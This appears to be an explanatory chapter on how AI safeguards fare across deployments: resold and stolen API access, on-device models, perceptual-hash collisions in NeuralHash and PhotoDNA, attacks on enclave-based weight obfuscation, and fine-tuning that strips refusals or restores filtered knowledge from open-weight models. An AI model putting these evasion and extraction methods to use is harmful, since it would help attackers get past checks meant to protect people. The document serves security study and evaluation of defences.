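Companies' misuse reports show what happens outside a contest, but only in the cases the companies caught. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Only one, a distillation campaign, used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean the stronger safeguards on those models worked, but people who evaded them completely wouldn't appear in the report.

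Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans:

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The July 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. The totals don't separate dangerous users from everyone else. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists signing up from an unsupported country and being under 18 among the grounds for a ban. The eightfold rise in bans could reflect better detection, more fake accounts or both.

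Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The 0.4% figure probably makes the system look more accurate than it is, and the error rate among real people could be much higher, because someone who registers thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal when they lose one.

### Resold access

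In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attributed their speed and low cost to automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). An API lets other programs send requests to a model. Only the attacks that used resold API access went through a service that could have refused them, and the passage doesn't separate these from attacks that used open models.

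A reseller collects accounts and forwards customers' requests through them. Qian found Claude access on sale in China for as little as 10% of the official price. The AI company sees the reseller's internet address instead of the customer's, and one account may carry requests from many people. If 20 strangers each send one flagged request through the same account, the company may close it even though none of them is running a search. An attacker whose requests are spread across many accounts can send thousands of flagged requests without reaching the limit on any one of them.

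Resale therefore prevents the company from knowing how many requests each person has sent, but the company can still read and refuse every request. In February 2026, Anthropic described one network of resold access with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If a company closed each account after 20 flagged requests, such a network could send 400,000 of them before losing its last account, even if nobody replaced any accounts. To stop the network, the company has to link the accounts and ban them together, as Anthropic tried to do with Alibaba's.

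The attacker doesn't gain the privacy of an offline trial either. The reseller can read everything sent through its server, and Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some resellers make their real profit from selling these logs. Customers also can't be sure which model they are querying. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 resellers and found widespread substitution. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. An attacker who tests a method through such a reseller may learn only that it works on some cheaper model.

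AI companies have responded mainly by making accounts harder to get. But Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person, so a selfie requirement raises the price of an account without preventing its sale. Okta recommends requiring a *passkey*, a login credential tied to a device, and says it has not yet seen one in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and criminals may not have needed passkeys while most services accept weaker credentials.

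### Stolen keys

Instead of buying a fake account, some attackers use a real customer's stolen *API key*, a long string that works like a password and identifies a developer's program to an AI service. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums uses stolen keys.

A stolen key makes the account's history misleading. The key's owner has passed any identity check and may have behaved well for years, and the attacker's requests arrive mixed with theirs. Anthropic's September report includes two such cases, in which all the attackers' requests passed through Anthropic's computers. In one, a lone activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month. In the other, criminals used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

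Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish the victim, so it is better to cancel the key. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials, which would limit how long a thief could use one.

Someone who steals a key gets only the access its owner had. One group described in Anthropic's report stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

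Victims may notice an attack even when the AI company doesn't. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the automated tools in the NCSC's warning are noisy on the networks they attack and easy to detect, though the agency expects future tools might be quieter.

### Customers whose requests the company doesn't keep

Privacy terms also limit what a hosted service can observe, because many businesses won't send confidential documents to a service that stores them. In 2025 OpenAI ordinarily kept developers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved business customers could arrange for it to keep none.

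Under a zero-retention agreement, the company can still run its classifiers while it handles a request, and refuse to answer. It can also keep counting flagged requests if it stores the classifier's results without the text. Anthropic's terms in 2025 allowed this for customers with such an agreement. For ordinary users, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven.

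The company can't review a zero-retention customer's past requests. If it discovers a new way past its filters in June, it can't check whether that customer used the method in May. It also can't compare the wording of the customer's requests over several weeks, so it is more likely to miss a task that someone has split into harmless-looking parts.

A business customer is easier to identify, since it has usually signed a contract and pays by invoice, but the AI company may not know who uses the customer's product. A travel firm with a chatbot might send a million people's questions through a single API key, and banning that key over one person's behaviour would cut off everyone else. OpenAI asks developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user to requests, so that it can block one person and leave the app running. It can count each person's requests separately only if the developer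 supplies the identifiers and makes it hard for a blocked user to sign up again.

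## AI models shipped on phones and computers

A company that agrees not to store a customer's requests can still refuse them, because the model runs on its own computers. If it puts the model on the customer's device, it can no longer refuse them either. An *on-device model* is stored and run on the user's own phone or computer. Some companies publish such models for anyone to download. Others, like the maker of the melanoma app, ship the model to every customer but still hope to keep it secret, because training it cost a lot or because people who understood it could evade it.

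The language features Apple introduced in 2024 used a model of about three billion parameters that runs on the phone, and a larger one on Apple's servers for harder requests.

| Protection | Server model | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on requests | Apple can enforce one | Works only while the model stays inside Apple's software |
| Record of requests | Possible, though Apple says it keeps none | None |
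| Filters on questions and answers | Run out of the user's reach | Ship with the model, so an attacker may remove them |
| Closing an account | Ends access | An extracted copy keeps working |
| Repairing a flaw | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches only devices that install the update |
| Refusals learned in training | Remain | Remain until somebody retrains the weights |

Apple chose not to keep records of requests, to protect privacy. An ordinary iPhone owner doesn't fully possess the on-device model, because the operating system limits what they can read and change. The last column applies in full only once someone extracts the model file from the phone.

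### Getting the model out of the app

Copying a model out of an Android app has often been easy. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps for AI models in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021). Of the apps that contained one, 41% had no protection for it, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the file. Other developers encrypted their models, but the researchers recovered decrypted models from 66% of the protected apps they tested by watching them run.

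A later tool, DeMistify (2024), gives an attacker free use of an app's model without a usable copy of the weights or any understanding of the model file. It finds the code that loads the model and prepares its input, then writes a script that makes the app run the model on whatever the attacker supplies. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Android apps (83%). This technique is called code lifting, and it also works on white-box ciphers.

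In their July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the model's input, its stored file, or the running process. Encrypting the stored file hinders only the attackers who target it. Huang and colleagues find that existing defences give only partial protection and reduce speed and convenience, but also that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how an app is deployed. For example, someone who plants a backdoor in an app's model still has to get the altered app onto other people's phones.

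### NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as people uploaded them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit *perceptual hash*. A perceptual hash should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, and differ only between pictures that look different. The hash of a password, by contrast, changes completely if one character changes.

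Apple (2021) described several safeguards. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted database and attach the result to the upload in a form the phone couldn't read. Apple's servers could read the matches only after an account had about 30 of them. The servers would then check the matching pictures with a second, secret hash, and staff would look at small copies before reporting anyone.

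Apple chose its threshold of 30 matches by assuming that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. At that rate, even a library of five million photos has less than a one in a trillion chance of 30 false matches if the errors are independent. However, the errors may not be independent. The researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), pointed out that people take bursts of nearly identical photos, so one false match could become several.

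Anyone who could inspect NeuralHash's code on the phone could also attack it. Apple still didn't plan to rely on keeping NeuralHash secret, because it wanted outside researchers to be able to inspect the code and confirm that it did only what Apple had promised.

Around 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working version of NeuralHash, extracted from iOS 14.3, which was already on people's phones. Within hours, someone had made a *collision*, two different-looking pictures with the same hash. An attacker with a copy of the network can alter a picture in small steps that each move its hash closer to the one they want. By early September, a website was showing photographs of kittens that shared a hash with a photograph of a dog.

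Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes two ways to misuse NeuralHash. In *evasion*, someone alters an illegal picture so that its hash no longer matches the database. Anyone with a copy of NeuralHash can check whether an alteration has worked, but people who wanted to avoid the scan could have turned off iCloud Photos. In *forgery*, someone alters innocent pictures so that their hashes match the database, then plants them on a victim. The forger would need to obtain a hash from the encrypted database, get about 30 such pictures into the victim's library, and get them past the second hash and the human reviewers.

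Apple replied that Ygvar had extracted a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, but the cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple's better argument was that the second hash stayed on its servers. A forger could test pictures against NeuralHash in private, but not against the second hash. Educated Guesswork cautions that this helps only if the two hashes fail on different pictures. As with image classifiers, a picture made to fool one may also fool the other.

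Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, according to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022). In a 2023 letter, described in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple explained that it had concluded it couldn't build the system without endangering users' security and privacy, and that scanning for one type of content would invite demands to scan for others. The second objection would apply even to a perfect hash, so we can't say that the collisions ended the plan.

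### Seventy thousand faces

Apple left NeuralHash on its devices and hasn't said what it now does. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and looked for collisions between unaltered photographs.

Collisions, in which two different pictures share a hash, should be extremely rare. If the 96 bits behaved randomly, any two pictures would have a 1 in 2^96 chance of colliding. A set of N pictures contains about N²/2 pairs, so somebody would need to hash roughly 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion, before a collision became likely. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found the first collision after about 2^16, or 70,000, and 12 collisions in the full set.

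Those photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one pair in 1.7 billion collided. A random hash of only 31 bits would collide about that often. NeuralHash uses its 96 bits poorly on faces because portraits have so much in common. Each bit should be 1 about half the time, but 30 of the 96 were 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of the portraits, and many bits tended to agree with each other. Blurring made this worse, and with heavily blurred portraits the first collision came after about 3,100 pictures. An equally large set of pictures without people had no collisions.

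Brad Dwyer had already found two natural collisions in NeuralHash in August 2021, among 1.43 million general photographs (Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021)), although the paper presents its collisions between celebrity portraits as the first. Pairs of those portraits collided at about 300 times the rate of pairs of Dwyer's photographs.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of 100 million portraits, 5.5% would share a hash with another. Apple planned to compare each photo with a database, not with everyone else's photos, so this isn't the rate at which it would have flagged innocent photos. If the database contained 100,000 portraits like these, about one innocent portrait in 17,000 would match one of them, a rate nearly 60 times Apple's worst-case assumption. But someone with 10,000 portraits would still expect less than one false match, far short of 30. Real photos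 probably collide less often, since the celebrity pictures are mostly close, frontal views.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had the network's weights but didn't need them for this attack. They ran NeuralHash on many pictures and compared the hashes. A hosted service that returned hashes would have worked equally well if it allowed 70,000 queries. But Apple's planned system would have given the user neither a hash nor a verdict, so the researchers could do the experiment only because the function ran on a device they controlled.

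### PhotoDNA, before and after somebody described it

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, does the same job for hundreds of technology companies. Microsoft has never published the method, but leaked code lets anyone run it. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long. Similar pictures get similar but not identical hashes, so a service counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their hashes is below a threshold.

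Microsoft doesn't disclose the threshold it uses, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried two values from the range that earlier researchers had recommended:

| Distance threshold | False matches among the portraits | Pictures hashed before the first | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | about 131,000 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 17.8% |

The European Commission has cited an estimate by PhotoDNA's co-creator, Hany Farid, of at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their results are far worse, but how much worse depends on what the estimate counts. If it means one error per 50 billion comparisons, a single false match in 20.5 billion pairs is roughly consistent with it, but the 32 false matches at the looser threshold are not.

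Those tests treated PhotoDNA as a black box. In March 2026, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large collection of test images. The paper showed that the hash ignores colour, because it uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and that an attacker can calculate a gradient.

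With this description of the internals, the researchers could alter a picture to give it exactly the same hash as another. Their attacks succeeded almost every time, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. Earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches. Unlimited trials had been enough to find accidental collisions, but knowing the internals let the researchers create them deliberately.

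Knowing the internals also mattered in a 2019 attack on Cylance's antivirus program, which used an AI model on the customer's computer to judge files. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber took the program apart on their own machine and found that it made special allowances for certain trusted programs, including a video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file could make the program judge the file harmless. Malware writers could have learned which files the program caught through private testing alone, but hardly any would have thought to try text from a game.

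### Splitting a model between an enclave and a graphics chip

One way to hide a model on a phone is to run it inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. But enclaves on phones and laptops have little memory, and they generally can't protect computation on the graphics chip, which does a language model's arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor.

Nearly all of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Designers therefore let the graphics chip do the multiplication, using weights that the enclave has disguised. The enclave then corrects the results.

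Suppose a layer has two columns of weights, (3, 4) and (2, −1), and the input is (2, 1). The correct outputs are 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The enclave doubles the first column, multiplies the second by 5 and swaps them, so the graphics chip receives (10, −5) and (6, 8). The chip returns 15 and 20. The enclave divides these by 5 and 2 to get 3 and 10, then swaps them to recover the correct outputs, 10 and 3. These corrections take far less computation than the multiplication.

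The phone's owner can read everything the graphics chip receives. They see the disguised columns but don't know the order or the multipliers.

### Why the directions give the weights away

We can picture each column of weights as an arrow. Scaling a column changes the arrow's length, and shuffling the columns changes their order, but neither changes any arrow's direction. This matters mainly when the attacker has another model's arrows to compare them with. A public model may provide these, because companies often start from one and *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually changes each column only slightly.

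In the example, the public model might have the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (2.1, −0.9). The disguised column (6, 8) points in almost exactly the same direction as the first and a very different direction from the second, so the attacker knows it matches the first. Real columns have hundreds of numbers, and unrelated ones rarely point the same way.

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang and colleagues used this idea to break five published defences. Their attack, ArrowMatch, finds the order of the columns from their directions, then estimates the columns' lengths by training on a small set of the protected model's answers.

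The same paper proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which stopped ArrowMatch almost completely by changing the direction of each column. The enclave picks a secret column v and adds a different multiple of it to each scaled column. If v is (5, −2), adding three times v to the doubled first column gives (21, 2). The graphics chip multiplies this by the input and returns 44. The enclave multiplies v by the input once, which gives 8, subtracts 3 × 8 from 44 to get 20, and halves that to get 10.

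### Two attacks on ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak saves work by using the same v for every column in a table. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this reuse. If a column has 768 numbers, v changes it along only one of 768 independent directions. A standard calculation finds the direction that the disguised columns share. The attacker then ignores that direction and matches what remains with the public model.

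This attack needs no queries to the protected model and no training data. It put at least 99.92% of the columns in the right place in each of six tests. The recovered text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

Using more secret columns helps protect the model. With 512 instead of 64, agreement with the original fell from 95.5% to 48.1% on one language task. But the attack still found the correct order for 99.98% of the columns, and the enclave had to do more computation for each answer.

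ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers use to build obfuscation. They based this on rewriting ArrowCloak's equations in the form of that problem. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument runs in the wrong direction, since an easy problem can also be written in the form of a hard one. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

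In September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) published a broader attack, Collapse, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They showed that seven published schemes draw on the same four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding multiples of a few shared columns. Six of the schemes use just one of these operations, and ArrowCloak combines three. Collapse works even on a disguise that uses all four.

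Three of the seven schemes, including ArrowCloak, change the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't study one version for long. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker, here the phone's owner, another view of the same weights. Suppose the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two views, and each view has two secret shared columns. The 64 disguised columns contain only 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 independent directions if both sets come from the same 32 original columns, and more if they don't. The attacker can compute this number, and so swaps columns in and out until the sets match.

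Once the attacker has lined up four views, they can separate what changes from what stays the same and subtract the secret columns. They then use the public model to find the original order, and train briefly to repair the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over ten combinations of model and task:

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArrowCloak's disguised weights, used as they are | 41.0% |
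| The public model | 62.5% |
| Weights that Collapse recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| The true weights | 91.1% |

Except in the first row, the attacker also trained on up to 1% of the original amount of task data.

### What the newest defences aim for

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a new defence that mixes the columns, so that each disguised column combines two originals, and mixes the rows as well. Against this defence, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.2%, no better than starting from the public model. But the researchers didn't adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they don't claim that the defence is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also passed a test against the attack it was designed to stop. On one sentiment task, the attacker reached 66.9% with the disguised weights and 51.2% without them, so some information may still leak.

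The defence is also slow. In a prototype, one layer of BERT, a small language model, took about 0.9 seconds. The graphics chip needed only 5 milliseconds of that, and disguising, transferring and correcting the numbers took the rest. At that speed, all 12 layers would take about 11 seconds. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by using the enclave only at the start and end of each run. Its protected models take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones. The paper also offers a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the weights, and neither of the 2026 attacks targeted its design.

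Even with a perfect disguise, the phone's owner would still have black-box access to the model, and could gain more if the enclave failed to resist a physical attack. Mao and colleagues say they do not aim to prevent attacks based on the model's answers, and they assume that the attacker can submit unlimited inputs.

The 62.5% figure makes black-box access look safer than it is on a phone. It applies to an attacker who stops after collecting a few labelled examples, as someone might if a hosted service limited their queries, but the phone's owner can keep collecting them.

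## Open-weight models

ArrowCloak is designed to stop a phone's owner from learning a model's weights. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer has no secret left to protect, but may still want to restrict what the model will do, for example to keep it from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

Any restriction on an open-weight model's behavior has to be in the weights, because a hosted service's filters, logs and account checks stay on the company's computers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter.

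### Why refusals don't last

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals. This adjusts the weights so that the model refuses certain requests, but it leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. Anyone who holds a copy can adjust the same weights again. Qi, Wei and colleagues note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough to remove refusals. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

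Developers have also tried *unlearning*, extra training meant to erase knowledge from a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best of them. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

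### Training against simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method intended to build a restriction that survives further training. In each training round, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how much forbidden knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It is also designed to preserve the model's other abilities.

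After 750 rounds, the researchers tested a model with eight billion parameters against 26 attacks, which by default lasted 500 steps. They measured its knowledge with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, where guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. The attacks raised the score of a model protected by RMU, an unlearning method, from 31.2% to 64.9%.

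TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The biology protection also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues retested a newer version of the protected model. They ran three of the original study's 1,000-step attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. TAR's designers had reported that two of these attacks failed and the third partly succeeded. In the retest, each attack's best run brought the biology score above 60%. The average result is a poor guide to the protection because someone with a private copy can repeat an attack and keep whichever run worked. Small changes to the training settings also made the attacks more reliable.

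The first version of the protected model scored about 25% in the usual test format but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its ordinary chat format, so much of the knowledge was still there. The newer version fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

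Qi and colleagues recommend rating the defences of open-weight models the way testers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about an open-weight model could likewise specify the attacker's data, methods and amount of training. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, says that researchers still use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. Newer defences also have limits, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) says that its own "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

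### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, and has to teach it to the model instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

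The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, over ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another defence, Circuit Breaking.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They point out that an attacker who can find the passage could simply read it. This holds when the passage is easy to follow, but a novice might still want the model to explain a difficult paper.

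Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

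The missing facts may not explain all of the resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers. The rewritten model then responded to fine-tuning more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the documents. So how slowly a model relearns a subject isn't a reliable measure of how little it knows.

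### Filtering words and suppressing subjects

Researchers extended this work in 2026, mostly with small models and harmless subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing RMU. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

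In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents in occasional training steps that pushed the model towards worse predictions of medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering words | Filtering documents, with suppression |
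|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew from three times to twenty times. But an attacker could undo the suppression in the largest model with 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used in its original training. We can't compare the 2.09 million directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and tests were different.

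Developers might also train a model so that its sensitive knowledge collects in one part of the weights, then remove that part before release. They could keep the complete model on their own servers for trusted customers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### The price of undoing a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, since an attacker who can run 100 steps could easily run more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. The blog post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates about $200, which is close to the cost of all four of the original study's fine-tuning runs.

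Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made research dataset, which had cost over $200,000 to create together with related datasets and tests. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. If so, the difficulty of collecting it will protect the model better than the price of computing does, at least against attackers without expert help.

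The cost also depends on the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79. It took 32 to 83 times as much computing as for a model a twentieth of the size, so the cost rose faster than the number of parameters. If the cost grew only in proportion to size beyond that point, restoring the ability in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost up to about $8,000. This estimate extrapolates to a model 100 times larger than any they tested, and language models may behave differently.

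Even a perfect safeguard can't make restoring an ability cost more than training a similar model from scratch, and the cost of training keeps falling. The blog post uses estimates that better methods cut the computing required by a factor of three each year, and that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. Together these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year, or 74 times cheaper after three years. If the cost of undoing a safeguard falls at the same rate, a developer who wants it to stay above $10,000 for three years needs a safeguard that costs about $740,000 to undo today. On these figures, safeguards in open weights delay attackers, as Denuvo does for games, but it is much harder to say how long a delay is enough.

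### OpenAI attacks its own model

A developer that can't count on its restrictions lasting can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, until it almost never refused, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

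In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The altered model did slightly better than o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It generally did better than other open models, though usually only slightly. Training it on hacking exercises helped little. Like o3, it failed every task in a set of simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach High in either subject.

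The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also used mid-2025 methods, but attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same weights indefinitely.

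OpenAI reduced several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. This seems to have made little difference, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar hosted model without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the relevant material almost completely.

Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because a series of small additions could together reach a dangerous level. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading developers of open models tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed.

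### A few months behind

A hosted service's refusals are less useful once an open model can do what the service refuses to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models "only several months" behind the best proprietary ones.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months. These are general estimates, and the gap may differ in biology or hacking. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did about as well on average as the hosted o3 on four further biology tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. But by then OpenAI was treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

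### What people gain from having the weights

Many people want open weights for harmless reasons. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to send confidential documents to a company, and the company can't close their account or withdraw the model. Honest users are therefore protected, as attackers are, because the company can't see or stop what they do. Tamirisa and colleagues also mention lower costs and academic safety research.

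Open weights also let outside researchers find faults that they would miss with queries alone. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access because it lets them run stronger attacks, study how a model reaches its answers and fine-tune it. For example, when Qi and colleagues retested TAR, the newer protected model scored close to chance on their questions, as if the knowledge had gone. They found that an attacker could recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the weights, which TAR's designers had published.

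*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that stronger access carries more risk. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe might limit that risk, because auditors never get a copy of the weights. For a hosted model, such access could keep most of the benefit of white-box testing.

Letting only selected auditors examine the weights wouldn't give ordinary users privacy or independence, and far fewer people would be able to look for faults. The company would also choose the auditors, watch their work and be able to end it, which is a problem if they find something embarrassing. A regulator or another independent body could choose the auditors instead, but the company would still have to protect the weights from them.

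Giving auditors controlled access before release could also help with open models. They could repeat a test like OpenAI's with their own methods while the developer could still delay publication or retrain the model. If they found the same fault a week after release, the developer could publish a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.
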